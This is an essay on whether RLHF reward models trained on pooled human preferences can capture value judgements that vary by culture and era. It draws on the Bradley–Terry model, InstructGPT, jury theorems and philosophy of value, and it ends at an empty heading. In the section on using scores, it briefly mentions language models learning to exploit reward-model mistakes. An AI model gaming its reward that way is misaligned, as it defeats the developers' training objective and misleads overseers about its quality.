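# Can pooled human preference data capture value judgements that depend on culture and era?

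## How do people's choices become a reward model, and what is in doubt?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices. A developer shows people two or more of a language model's answers to the same request and records which one they choose. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices, and uses the scores to change how the language model answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. AI systems now do much of the judging, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

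Choices are attractive because they require no definition of a good answer. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. A reader can prefer one without having a rule for good poems, whereas the question of who is president has a plain right answer. Developers collect choices on both sorts of request and usually train one reward model on all of them. Some of the judgements behind these choices would hold anywhere, but others hold only for a particular culture or period, and it is not obvious that a model trained on everybody's choices together can learn those.

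Suppose that people send a chatbot these five requests, and that the chatbot offers two answers to each:

- At what temperature does water boil at sea level? One answer is 100 °C, the other 90 °C.
- Is the mushroom in this description poisonous? One answer is yes, the other no.
- Write a condolence message to a colleague whose mother has died. One draft is religious and promises prayers; the other is secular and offers sympathy and help.
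- Design a poster for a concert. One layout is sparse, the other bright and crowded.
- What should a loaf of bread cost? One answer is $2, the other $6.

The boiling point doesn't depend on who is judging. The mushroom is poisonous to anyone who eats it, because of how human bodies work. The right condolence message depends on the family, a good poster may depend on the decade, and the price of bread depends on the town and the year. Yet in all five cases a person can pick one of the two answers, and the resulting records have the same form.

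### Collecting the choices

A preference dataset is a collection of records. To make each record, the developer has a language model write several responses to a prompt, which is the user's request, and a person chooses among them. According to Lambert, the approach works well partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the best-documented early case. The project hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking gives a choice for every pair of responses, so four responses yield six choices and nine yield 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Over 96% of the project's data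 was in English, and the contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, the project had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Where contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

Other projects ask the question differently. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, while the public comparison site Arena lets people declare a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce graded answers to a binary signal before training, keeping only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

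Each choice in these records shows only that a person preferred one response to whatever else was on the screen. Lambert points out that every response in a comparison may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the choice. If a chatbot describes a deadly mushroom as "safe to eat" in one response and as "safe once you have boiled it" in the other, a careful person may choose the second, and the dataset will then contain a preference for bad advice. Likewise, a choice of $2 over $6 as the price of a loaf doesn't show whether $3 would have been better than either.

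The other doubt is whether the chooser applied a personal standard at all. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, gave them written instructions, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. A contractor who picked the secular condolence message might have been following their own beliefs, a guess about the bereaved family, or a sentence in the instructions, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

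### Turning choices into scores

Pooling means training one model on many people's choices without telling it who made which. The formula that developers normally use is much older than language models: *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of work on paired comparisons that includes Thurstone in 1927, Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959. It goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, and it gives the probability that a person will prefer response a to response b:

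P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Say the sparse poster has a score of 2 and the crowded poster a score of 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73. So a score difference of 1 means about a 73% chance that a person will prefer the sparse poster. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. (The resemblance to the contractors' 73% agreement rate is a coincidence. Two people who each independently chose the sparse poster with probability 0.73 would agree only about 61% of the time.)

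The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. For each choice, training applies a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is larger the worse the model predicted that choice. For the two posters, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose the sparse one and 1.31 if they chose the crowded one. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all the choices. If 73 out of 100 people chose the sparse poster, and the network could fit that pair in isolation, the total would be smallest when the sparse poster scored almost exactly 1 higher than the crowded one. In practice, the network fits thousands of pairs at once and carries over what it has learned from one prompt to another, so it can score responses that nobody has judged.

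The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both posters' scores makes them 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted probability is still 73%. The same holds for any constant c, since (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). However many choices are collected, they can't determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by convention, so they shifted their scores to make the answers their contractors had written average zero.

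Published reward models show how loosely preference data determine the scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten of them score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another. That gap does not mean the first model rated the answers as worse. The spread of the scores also varied greatly, which an added constant cannot explain, so it would be unwise to assume that the 73% reading applies to score differences in every published reward model.

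The constant could even be different for every prompt because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, the choices constrain only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If a condolence message scored 5 and an answer about the price of bread scored 3, the scores would not show that the message was the better answer or that either was good.

### Putting the scores to use

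Developers mostly use the scores in one of three ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model trained too hard to raise its score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In rejection sampling, the language model writes many responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), and the developer trains it further on the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user receives the highest-scoring one, with no further training.

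In direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, developers train the language model on the preference dataset without building a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues observe that the method captures equivalent preference relationships from the data, so dropping the reward model does not by itself remove the difficulties of pooling.

Selecting by score can turn a majority preference into a uniform practice, even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the religious condolence message and that the reward model has learned this perfectly. Best-of-N sampling between the two drafts will then deliver the religious one every time, including to the 27% who prefer the other. For the boiling point, by contrast, everyone would want the same answer.

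### What is in doubt

Whether pooled preference data can capture all five kinds of judgement is three separate questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

The Bradley–Terry model contains no term for the person choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, and adds that real data often violate them. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the textbook, Lambert includes the annotator's culture among the things a reward model combines into a single number, along with taste, tone and screen layout. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context in this sense, and the date of the choice can be too. A 73–27 split on the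 condolence message could therefore come from one population in which everybody hesitates, or from two communities that are each quite certain of opposite preferences.

There is some evidence that a reward model trained on some people's choices can predict the choices of others. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the group left out of training, slightly below the 72.4% they predicted in the groups they were trained on. This is encouraging for pooling among people who share a standard, but because the same company had screened and instructed all the contractors, the result has little bearing on people whose standards differ.

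A developer could label each choice with information such as the annotator's country or the year, and train a conditional reward model, which takes the label as an input along with the prompt and the response. Ouyang and colleagues proposed models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. They warned that someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and that a model built for one group might affect everybody else. A country label is also of little use if hardly anyone from that country made any choices, or if the language model never offered a response that people there would have wanted. Even with enough data, labels are coarse. A place and a date might be nearly enough for a question about the price of bread, if the dataset recorded them, but knowing that a bereaved family is Brazilian is not enough to determine whether its members pray.

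Developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts choices it has not yet seen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, cautioned that evaluating a model with the same pool of people who trained it shows only that the model has fitted their ratings, not that the ratings capture what anyone cares about. Its labelling tasks often had no unambiguous right answer. If most annotators mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also be wrong, and a toxicologist can show the error. No comparable outside check exists for value judgements that depend on culture and era. A developer who doubts the model's score on such a judgement can ask more people, but must then decide which people, with what training and from what decade, have the standing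 to correct it.

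## Which facts depend on human beings, and which on a particular culture?

Philosophers have tried to distinguish facts that hold regardless of human beings, facts that hold only in relation to human beings, and judgements that are correct only by the standards of one group or period. Whether a mushroom is poisonous to people is a fact of the second kind, since a substance is poisonous only to particular kinds of organism. A toxicologist can still overrule a crowd about the mushroom, because the crowd's opinion doesn't change its effects. Which kind a judgement belongs to affects what would count as a mistake in it, and therefore whether asking more people, or better-informed people, would help.

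### Boiling water and poisonous mushrooms

A non-anthropocentric fact is one that would hold, and could be stated, without reference to human beings. The boiling point of water at sea level is a good example. Physicists from another planet could measure the same boiling point at the same pressure in their own units, even though people invented the Celsius scale and "sea level" refers to the pressure at the surface of one planet.

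An anthropocentric fact holds only in relation to human needs, capacities or responses. *Anthropocentric Realism about Values* (Van Norden, 2014), an essay on the American philosopher Joel Kupperman, uses poison as an example. Breathing pure carbon dioxide poisons people but not plants, and in terms of physics alone, nothing is poisonous. Yet whether something is poisonous to humans is a matter of fact, even if no person or culture knows the answer. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous even if a village has eaten it for generations and blames the deaths on bad luck.

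Kupperman and Van Norden hold a position that Van Norden calls anthropocentric realism. They think that talk of good and bad makes sense only because human beings exist, with their particular needs and limitations, but that no individual or culture can make something good by believing it to be. A Platonic realist thinks that values would exist even if there had never been any people. A relativist thinks that the truth of a value judgement depends on the perspective of a person or group.

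In environmental ethics, "anthropocentric" usually describes the view that human interests come first. A person can reject that view, and think that a forest matters for its own sake, while agreeing that "poisonous to humans" is an anthropocentric fact in the sense used here.

Deaths can show that a mushroom is poisonous, but there is no test that plain for whether a goal is worth having, so extending the point from poisons to values needs an argument. Van Norden starts with means. If a novice runner chooses to enter a marathon, he ought to train, say, four days a week for 18 weeks. Entering is a personal choice, but if that training is the best preparation for someone like him, then it is true whatever anyone believes that he ought to train this way if he enters. Van Norden then argues that people can also be wrong about ends. Someone who wanted money only for its own sake would do best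 to collect Confederate banknotes, which are much easier to get than US dollars. Those notes can't buy anything, so money must be desirable for the other things it can get.

That seems a fair argument against a few bad goals, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between a sparse poster and a crowded one. The conditional is more useful for the five requests. For example, "If the family is devout and would want prayers, send the religious message" could be true for everybody, including a reader who would hate to receive it.

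### Williams's absolute conception

The philosopher Bernard Williams tried to distinguish more exactly between the world and the human view of it. Hilary Putnam described and attacked this attempt in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992). Williams asked his readers to imagine describing the world before it contained any observers. They might say that the grass was green, but he thought this would mean only that it would have looked green to creatures with eyes like ours. Without words like "green", the description would contain only properties such as size, mass and charge. Williams called this the absolute conception of the world, a description that any investigators might reach, even if they were very different from human beings.

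Williams also used the idea to contrast science with ethics. If scientists everywhere came to agree, the best explanation could be that things really are as they believe. People might come to agree about ethics too, but he thought that explanation of their agreement would be wrong.

Williams thought that people know that grass is green and that ethical statements can be true, even though both fall outside the absolute conception. But he distinguished colour words, which serve interests that all human beings share because human biology fixes them, from words such as "chaste", which serve the interests of a particular community. He therefore separated what any investigator could find, what holds for humans, and what holds within one social world.

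Among other objections, Putnam doubted that colours belong on the human side of the line. Roughly, a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours, and that is a relation between the surface and light, not between the surface and people. He also doubted that physics could explain the human perspectives it leaves out. Physics might in principle predict every movement of a baker's and a customer's hands, but it could not explain why the loaf cost $2, because "supply" and "demand" can't be defined in the language of physics.

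His most serious objection concerned convergence. Investigators converge when they come to believe the same thing, but Williams had suggested that there are no fully determinate facts about what people believe. If so, whether two groups of investigators have converged depends on how someone interprets them, and the absolute conception is absolute only from a local perspective.

Part of Williams's answer appears in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (Putnam, 2001). Williams denied that the absolute conception would be better than other descriptions. He wrote that to understand themselves, people need concepts rooted in their own culture and history. He added that the "we" in such statements can mean human beings, as opposed to other possible creatures, or a much smaller group.

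Sorting the five requests doesn't require a single vocabulary that could describe everything, an idea that Putnam's objections seriously weaken. Putnam himself accepted that "hot" presupposes a standard, which comes partly from human bodies and partly from the context, and that a temperature in degrees would avoid this. For any judgement, we can ask what would have to be different for the answer to change: the water, human bodies, or a community's customs.

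### Properties that depend on responses

What makes a mushroom poisonous is its effect on the body. What makes a message considerate or a poster attractive seems to have more to do with how people react to it. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how suitable judges respond, or would respond, to that thing. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, a survey of the subject, describes such properties as "anthropocentric dispositions". The general form, which Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, applies to wrongness, looks like this:

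x is wrong = for any being of sort B, if that being considered x under conditions C, it would disapprove of x.

Much of the argument is about who should count as B and what the conditions C should be.

A property can match people's responses without being response-dependent. In good light, people with normal sight judge square tiles to be square and red tiles to be red. Yates, following the philosopher Crispin Wright, explains that the judgements of squareness reflect a shape the tile already has, whereas the judgements of redness can be thought of as determining what counts as red. Plato raised the same problem when he asked whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. A perfect record of what the gods loved would not settle the question. A preference dataset has the same limitation, because unanimous choices of "100 °C" and unanimous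 choices of the sparse poster would look alike.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions (Lewis, 1999). People can therefore be mistaken about values, because someone who is tired or misinformed may fail to value what they would value under better conditions. Lewis also asked who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, points out that if people's responses differ, there may be nothing that everybody would tend to value, and so no values. If a value only has to produce the response in some people, what counts as a value may differ from person to person.

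Vallentyne would allow that an action is neither permissible nor impermissible if some suitable judges approve of it and others disapprove, but he thinks the account becomes implausible if there are too many such cases. Condolence messages would produce many such cases if the suitable judges were all of humanity.

John McDowell, another British philosopher, put less weight on what people happen to feel. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) he defended values against the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who had argued that objective values would have to be very strange things, with a demand to be pursued built into them. McDowell compared values to colours, which are real although they depend on how things look to us. But he insisted, and repeated in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), that a valuable thing merits a response, whereas a red thing merely elicits one. A flattering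 letter, for instance, may please a grieving colleague without giving them good reason to be pleased.

David Wiggins held a related view in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). A Japanese summary, *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」*, describes the essay as an attempt to keep subjectivism without falling into excessive relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* classes both McDowell and Wiggins as anthropocentric realists, though of a "less-than-robust" kind.

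McDowell's version explains flattery better but is harder to test. A survey can establish what people approve of, but whether they have good reason to approve is another value judgement. Lewis's version reduces questions of value to questions of psychology, which seem easier to answer with data, but nobody can put annotators in ideal conditions.

### Today's responses, or those of the time?

Suppose that in 1950 nearly everyone in a town would have welcomed a condolence message promising prayers and found a secular one cold. By 2026 the town has become secular, and most people find the promise of prayers presumptuous. Suppose also that a considerate message is one the townspeople would approve of after thinking it over. Was a religious message sent in 1950 considerate?

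If the standard varies with the time, the condolence message sent in 1950 is judged by people's responses in 1950, and it was considerate. The same message sent in 2026 would not be. If we fix the standard by people's responses in 2026, the message was already inconsiderate in 1950, although nobody then could have noticed. That seems wrong for a condolence message.

Most people have the opposite intuition about cruelty. Yates quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who wrote that if everybody came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would show that everybody had deteriorated and would not make it permissible. Vallentyne says the same of torture for fun. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, observes that slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible. The condemnation of slavery may be a contingent judgement, since history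 may well have had to go a particular way for people to reach it, but it doesn't follow that slavery was wrong only by later standards.

Lewis denied that his theory implied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that it came "too close for comfort". The usual remedy is to add the word "actual" to the definition, so that cruelty is wrong if actual people, as they now are, would disapprove of it. If a future population enjoyed cruelty, that would not change whether it is wrong.

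Vallentyne argues that this remedy removes the dependence on responses altogether. He compares it to how people use the word "water". They identify water as the clear stuff that flows in rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and H₂O would still be water if something else flowed in rivers. Likewise, if we use today's disapproval to pick out, say, inflicting needless pain, then wrongness is inflicting needless pain, and doing so would still be wrong if everyone stopped disapproving. He concludes that fixed accounts of this kind are a form of objectivism.

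What "today" refers to also depends on the speaker. In one version of the fixed account that Vallentyne describes, the responses that count are those of the speaker's society at the time of the claim. A resident of the town in 1950 would then have used the 1950 standard and called the secular message of 2026 cold. Each speaker applies one standard to every period, but which standard that is depends on when they are speaking.

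Yates summarises another objection, from Peter Railton. Suppose that people come to reproduce by cloning and stop caring about biological kinship. Ed, a clone, shares a taxi with Ethan, who is his kin though neither knows it, and with Bill, whose conversation he would find more fulfilling. If today's responses fix the standard, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, and future people who disagree have become insensitive to the value of kinship. Railton objects that we then have no way to make sense of certain kinds of moral change.

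McDowell nevertheless defends the fixed version. *Values vs. secondary qualities* (López de Sa, 2006) had argued that, depending on how he is read, McDowell either keeps his realism but fails to answer Mackie, or answers Mackie but endangers his realism. McDowell replied that there could have been people unable to recognise values, but that this no more threatens the reality of values than the possibility of people without colour vision threatens the reality of colours. He added that our conception of values is "a work in progress", so fixing the standard must not imply that we already have everything right.

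It seems reasonable to keep the standard for cruelty fixed and let the standard for condolences vary by culture and era. A reward model that is trained once and never updated keeps both fixed, because it scores everything by the standards its raters held when they made their choices.

### Taste and price

Ana says that the sparse concert poster is better, and Ben says that the crowded one is. If each is only saying which one they like, then they don't disagree, because "Ana likes the sparse one" and "Ben likes the crowded one" can both be true. If there is a plain fact about which poster is better, one of them is mistaken. Many philosophers find both accounts unsatisfying, and have looked for a way for Ana and Ben to contradict each other without either being mistaken.

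Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), proposed that the truth of such claims is relative to a perspective, so Ana and Ben can contradict each other while each believes something true from their own perspective. In 2005, the linguist Peter Lasersohn argued that sentences with words such as "fun" and "tasty" mean the same thing for everybody, but that their truth depends on a judge. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) makes truth depend on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim, who need not be the person who made it. On his account, if Ana comes to prefer crowded posters, she should take back her earlier praise of the sparse one, even though it was appropriate when she gave it.

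Crispin Wright's *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021) explains the appeal of letting truth vary with the assessor. One person can then really deny what another asserts without either claim being true or false absolutely. McDowell thinks philosophers can accept blameless disagreement without making truth relative in this way. There may be a truth neither party can discover, or one party may have found it while the other, through no fault of their own, can't see the force of the argument. Hume thought competent critics could settle some disputes about taste. But for a poster meant to look right to concert-goers in a particular decade, it is hard to see what the undiscovered truth would be, and relativity to a standard seems the more natural description.

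The price of bread also depends on what people think, but in another way. The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), called a fact institutional if it exists because people collectively accept it. A piece of printed paper is a ten-dollar note because people accept that such paper counts as money. If they all stopped, the paper would still exist but would no longer be money, as happened with Confederate notes. But while the acceptance lasts, one person's opinion makes no difference. A shopper who thinks the note is worthless is wrong, and anyone can check by spending it. Van Norden gives a similar example from baseball, where three strikes put a batter out only because people have agreed that they do, yet a batter who disagrees is still out.

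The question "What should a loaf of bread cost?" might be about what shops in a particular town charge this year, the most a person would pay for it, or what price would be fair. An annotator who chooses $2 could be answering any of these. Shop prices vary enormously with place and date, but they are a matter of fact rather than taste. A judgement can therefore depend on culture and era and still have a correct answer, as long as somebody specifies the place and time.

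### Judging and reporting

"This is rude" and "people there think this is rude" are different claims, and the second can be true no matter who says it. Suppose people in some town think it is rude to call a stranger by their first name. A visitor who sees nothing wrong with first names can still report the custom accurately, and a resident who denies it exists is mistaken. Likewise, "most families in this parish would welcome the promise of prayers" is true or false regardless of what the speaker thinks of prayer.

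Williams made a similar point about "chaste", which Putnam illustrates with a villager named Matilda. If the villagers use the word in a settled way, it can simply be true that Matilda is chaste. An outsider who doesn't share the concerns behind the word can know that the villagers apply it to her correctly, but will not call her chaste.

Etiquette shows that people can apply a standard they don't accept, and not just report others' opinions about it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston), the 1989 symposium in which Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith uses the British philosopher Philippa Foot's example of the rule that a letter written in the third person must be answered in the third person. You can recognise that rule and apply it correctly without wanting to follow it. Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. Someone who only recognises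 the norm can still apply it to a letter that nobody else has seen, which a tally of past opinions would not allow.

Reporting on unfamiliar cases may be harder than it looks. Putnam, drawing on the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch and on McDowell, considers someone who has studied how people use the word "cruel" without imaginatively sharing their concerns. This person could predict that people will call torture cruel, but would be baffled when people described an apparent kindness as a subtle form of cruelty, or said that some harsh-looking act was not cruel in the circumstances.

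To avoid taking sides, a developer might train a model only to report what each group thinks. If Putnam is right, such a model could do well on obvious cases but badly on subtle ones, unless it had picked up the concerns behind the words. But his argument is a thought experiment about people, and a model trained on a great many subtle cases might do better than the outsider he imagines.

### Does disagreement between cultures prove relativism?

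Cultures disagree about values, but Van Norden thinks it plainly doesn't follow that no value judgement can be correct for all of them. Many people make this inference, and he considers it the argument against realism that students find most captivating. When he was writing, about 40% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that God had created human beings in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years. That doesn't mean there is no fact about whether humans evolved. A relativist might reply that only ignorance or bias prevents people from accepting evolution, but a realist could then give the same explanation of why John C. Calhoun, an obviously intelligent American politician, defended slavery.

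The better argument is that the absence of moral facts best explains how much people disagree and how they disagree. Van Norden can't rule this out, but he believes that nobody has described the disagreements in enough detail to make it convincing. In one of his cases, from the Greek historian Herodotus, the Greeks cremated their dead parents while the Callatians supposedly ate theirs, and each people was horrified by the other's practice. Van Norden replies that both were honouring their parents by disposing of their remains respectfully. He borrows Hume's comparison with the Rhine and the Rhone, which flow north and south but rise in the same mountains and are moved by the same gravity. Courage, too, may look very different in a society at war and in one at peace.

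Some differences may arise because no single way of life has room for every value. A close-knit small town offers trust and company but can be stifling, and a large city offers freedom at the risk of loneliness. Choosing one does not show that the other's values are unreal. Comparing societies can also help people judge their own better. The French essayist Montaigne condemned the killing and eating of prisoners in Brazil, but he thought it less barbarous than the European practice of torturing living people.

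Van Norden also thinks that writers have exaggerated how much cultures differ. Later scholars cast serious doubt on Margaret Mead's account of carefree adolescent sexuality in Samoa and refuted Benjamin Whorf's claim that the Hopi language can't express discrete units of time. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a list of nearly universal features of human societies, including prohibitions on theft and rituals for mourning the dead.

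These replies show that disagreement alone does not establish relativism. But the funeral example also shows that a shared value may settle little about how to act. A Greek who had to arrange a Callatian funeral knowing only that people should honour their parents would get it badly wrong. A shared value can also be stated so vaguely that no practice could conflict with it, although "Honour your dead parents" does at least rule out some things, such as leaving them on a rubbish heap.

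Van Norden discusses Xunzi, an ancient Confucian philosopher who held that people had invented mourning rituals, but that the rituals were objectively justified because they served human needs, including the need to express and shape grief. Xunzi also believed that the ancient sage-kings had found the single best version of these rituals. Van Norden agrees that the rituals are justified but not that one version is best, and thinks that visiting his own parents' grave with flowers is just as good. If he is right, human beings generally need to mourn, but the proper form of mourning depends on the community. People who ask a chatbot for a condolence message mostly need help with the form.

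Agreement between cultures would not answer the question either. If Williams is right about ethics, every culture could choose the same condolence message without that being evidence that they had all discovered a fact, since they might all have been influenced by the same films.

### Placing the five requests

| Request | What the answer depends on | Kind of fact or judgement | What philosophers dispute |
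|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of water | Water and air pressure | Non-anthropocentric fact | Putnam doubts that any single vocabulary describes the world apart from human perspectives, though not that water boils at 100 °C |
| Poisonous mushroom | The mushroom and the human body | Anthropocentric fact | Hardly anything about poison, but a great deal about whether values resemble it, as Van Norden believes |
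| Condolence message | The human need to mourn, and the family's beliefs and customs | Anthropocentric as to the need; culture-relative as to the form | Whether there is one best form (Xunzi) or several equally good ones (Van Norden); whose responses count, and from when |
| Concert poster | How viewers respond, perhaps in a particular decade | Culture-relative and contingent | Whether both sides can be right by their own standards (Kölbel, Lasersohn, MacFarlane), or whether one may be blamelessly wrong (McDowell) |
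| Price of bread | Currency, shops, town and year; for a fair price, also a standard of fairness | Institutional fact if the question is what shops charge; value judgement if it is what would be fair | Whether a fair price is anything more than a price that people accept |

Some philosophers would classify the entries in the table differently. A Platonist might group "do not mock the bereaved" with the boiling point of water, as something that would hold even if human beings had never existed. Mackie would have disagreed. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and Des Cannibales* (2022) describes Mackie's "error theory" as the idea that ordinary moral judgements are all false. But even Mackie could accept that most families in a particular parish would welcome the promise of prayers, because for that report to be true, the families only need to exist and have those feelings.

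## When does combining many judgements find a correct answer?

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous or whether most families in a parish would welcome the promise of prayers. A developer who doesn't know the answer could ask many people and go with the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out conditions under which this works very well. His jury theorem is probably the best reason to expect pooling to work, but one of its assumptions fails when the right answer differs between cultures.

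### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out what it assumes:

- One of the answers is correct, and it is the same answer for every judge.
- The judges are independent, so that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is.
- Each judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.

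If all this holds, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. Say each judge is right 60% of the time. With three judges, the chance that all three are right is 21.6% and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2%, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 judges this rises to 75%, and with 101 judges to about 98%. But if each judge were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right only 2% of the time.

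Independence is hard to achieve, because judges who have never met can still share evidence, training or a misleading photograph. If all 101 judges took their answer from a guidebook that was right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were not independent in Condorcet's sense, because they shared written instructions and a chat room.

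The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the shared evidence sometimes misleads most judges. Adding judges still helps, but only up to a limit. If one mushroom description in five would lead most readers to the wrong answer, even a very large crowd will be right only about 80% of the time.

The assumption that there is a correct answer can hold even when the answer is a fact that a society has created, such as a parish's mourning customs or the price that shops in a town charge for bread, as long as that fact exists before the vote. But some judgements of taste may only express what people want, in which case there is no correct answer for a majority to find.

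### Two cultures with opposite answers

Suppose that people from two cultures judge the two condolence messages. In the first culture the religious message is the right one to send, and in the second it is the secular one. The first culture supplies 60% of the judges, and everybody applies their own culture's standard with 90% accuracy. The chance that a randomly chosen judge picks the religious message is then

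0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The 0.04 comes from members of the second culture who made a mistake by their own standard. A majority of 101 such judges will favour the religious message about 95% of the time. With 1,001 judges, the chance that it won't is less than one in a million. So collecting more data makes the pooled result more likely to match the larger culture's answer and never reveals that there was a second answer. The Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often people prefer them to the others on average, would give the same result.

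These judges are much more accurate than the ones in Condorcet's example, who were right only 60% of the time, but pooling their judgements still gives the second culture the wrong answer almost every time. The 58–42 split doesn't look suspicious, because a single culture whose members each had a 58% chance of being right would produce the same split.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses theorems in which each voter judges what is correct for them personally, and the majority tends to find what is correct for most of them. That would be useful for choosing the one inscription on a town's war memorial, but less useful for writing condolences, since each family gets its own message.

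When the same people answer many questions, how often they agree with each other provides information that the tally for each question doesn't. On a question where the two cultures have opposite answers, two members of the same culture will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and members of different cultures will agree 18% of the time. Anyone who knew which person gave each answer could soon separate the groups.

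### Finding an answer key by looking at agreement

Anthropologists often don't know the right answers to the questions they ask, or which of their informants (the people they interview) know them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed cultural consensus theory, a way to estimate both at once. They assume that one answer key applies to everybody, that informants answer independently, and that a given informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question. An informant's competence, D, is the probability that they know an answer rather than having to guess. On a true-or-false question, an informant who doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time, so someone with a competence of 0.8 gives the right answer 90% of the time.

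Two informants, i and j, can give the same answer because both know it or because at least one of them guessed and the answers happened to match. For true-or-false questions, the probabilities add up to

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, so DᵢDⱼ = 2 × P(match) − 1.

The researcher can count the matches without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose Rosa, Luis and Marta each answer 100 questions. Rosa and Luis match on 86, Rosa and Marta on 77, and Luis and Marta on 74. The products of their competences are therefore 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve Rosa and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So Rosa's competence is 0.9, which makes Luis's 0.8 and Marta's 0.6. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and real answers never fit them all exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use factor analysis,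 a statistical method, to find the competences that fit best.

The next step is to estimate the answer key using Bayes' theorem, starting from even odds, which gives more weight to informants who know more. With these competences, Rosa is right 95% of the time, or 19 times for every time she is wrong. For Luis the odds are 9 to 1 and for Marta 4 to 1. If Rosa answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 19 in favour of "false", a probability of about 65%. If all three answer "true", the odds are 684 to 1 in favour of "true".

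Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, corrected for guessing. The method also got the right answer to every question but one. It wrongly gave Burton as the actor who played Spartacus, because most of the students believed he had.

### Testing whether there is one key

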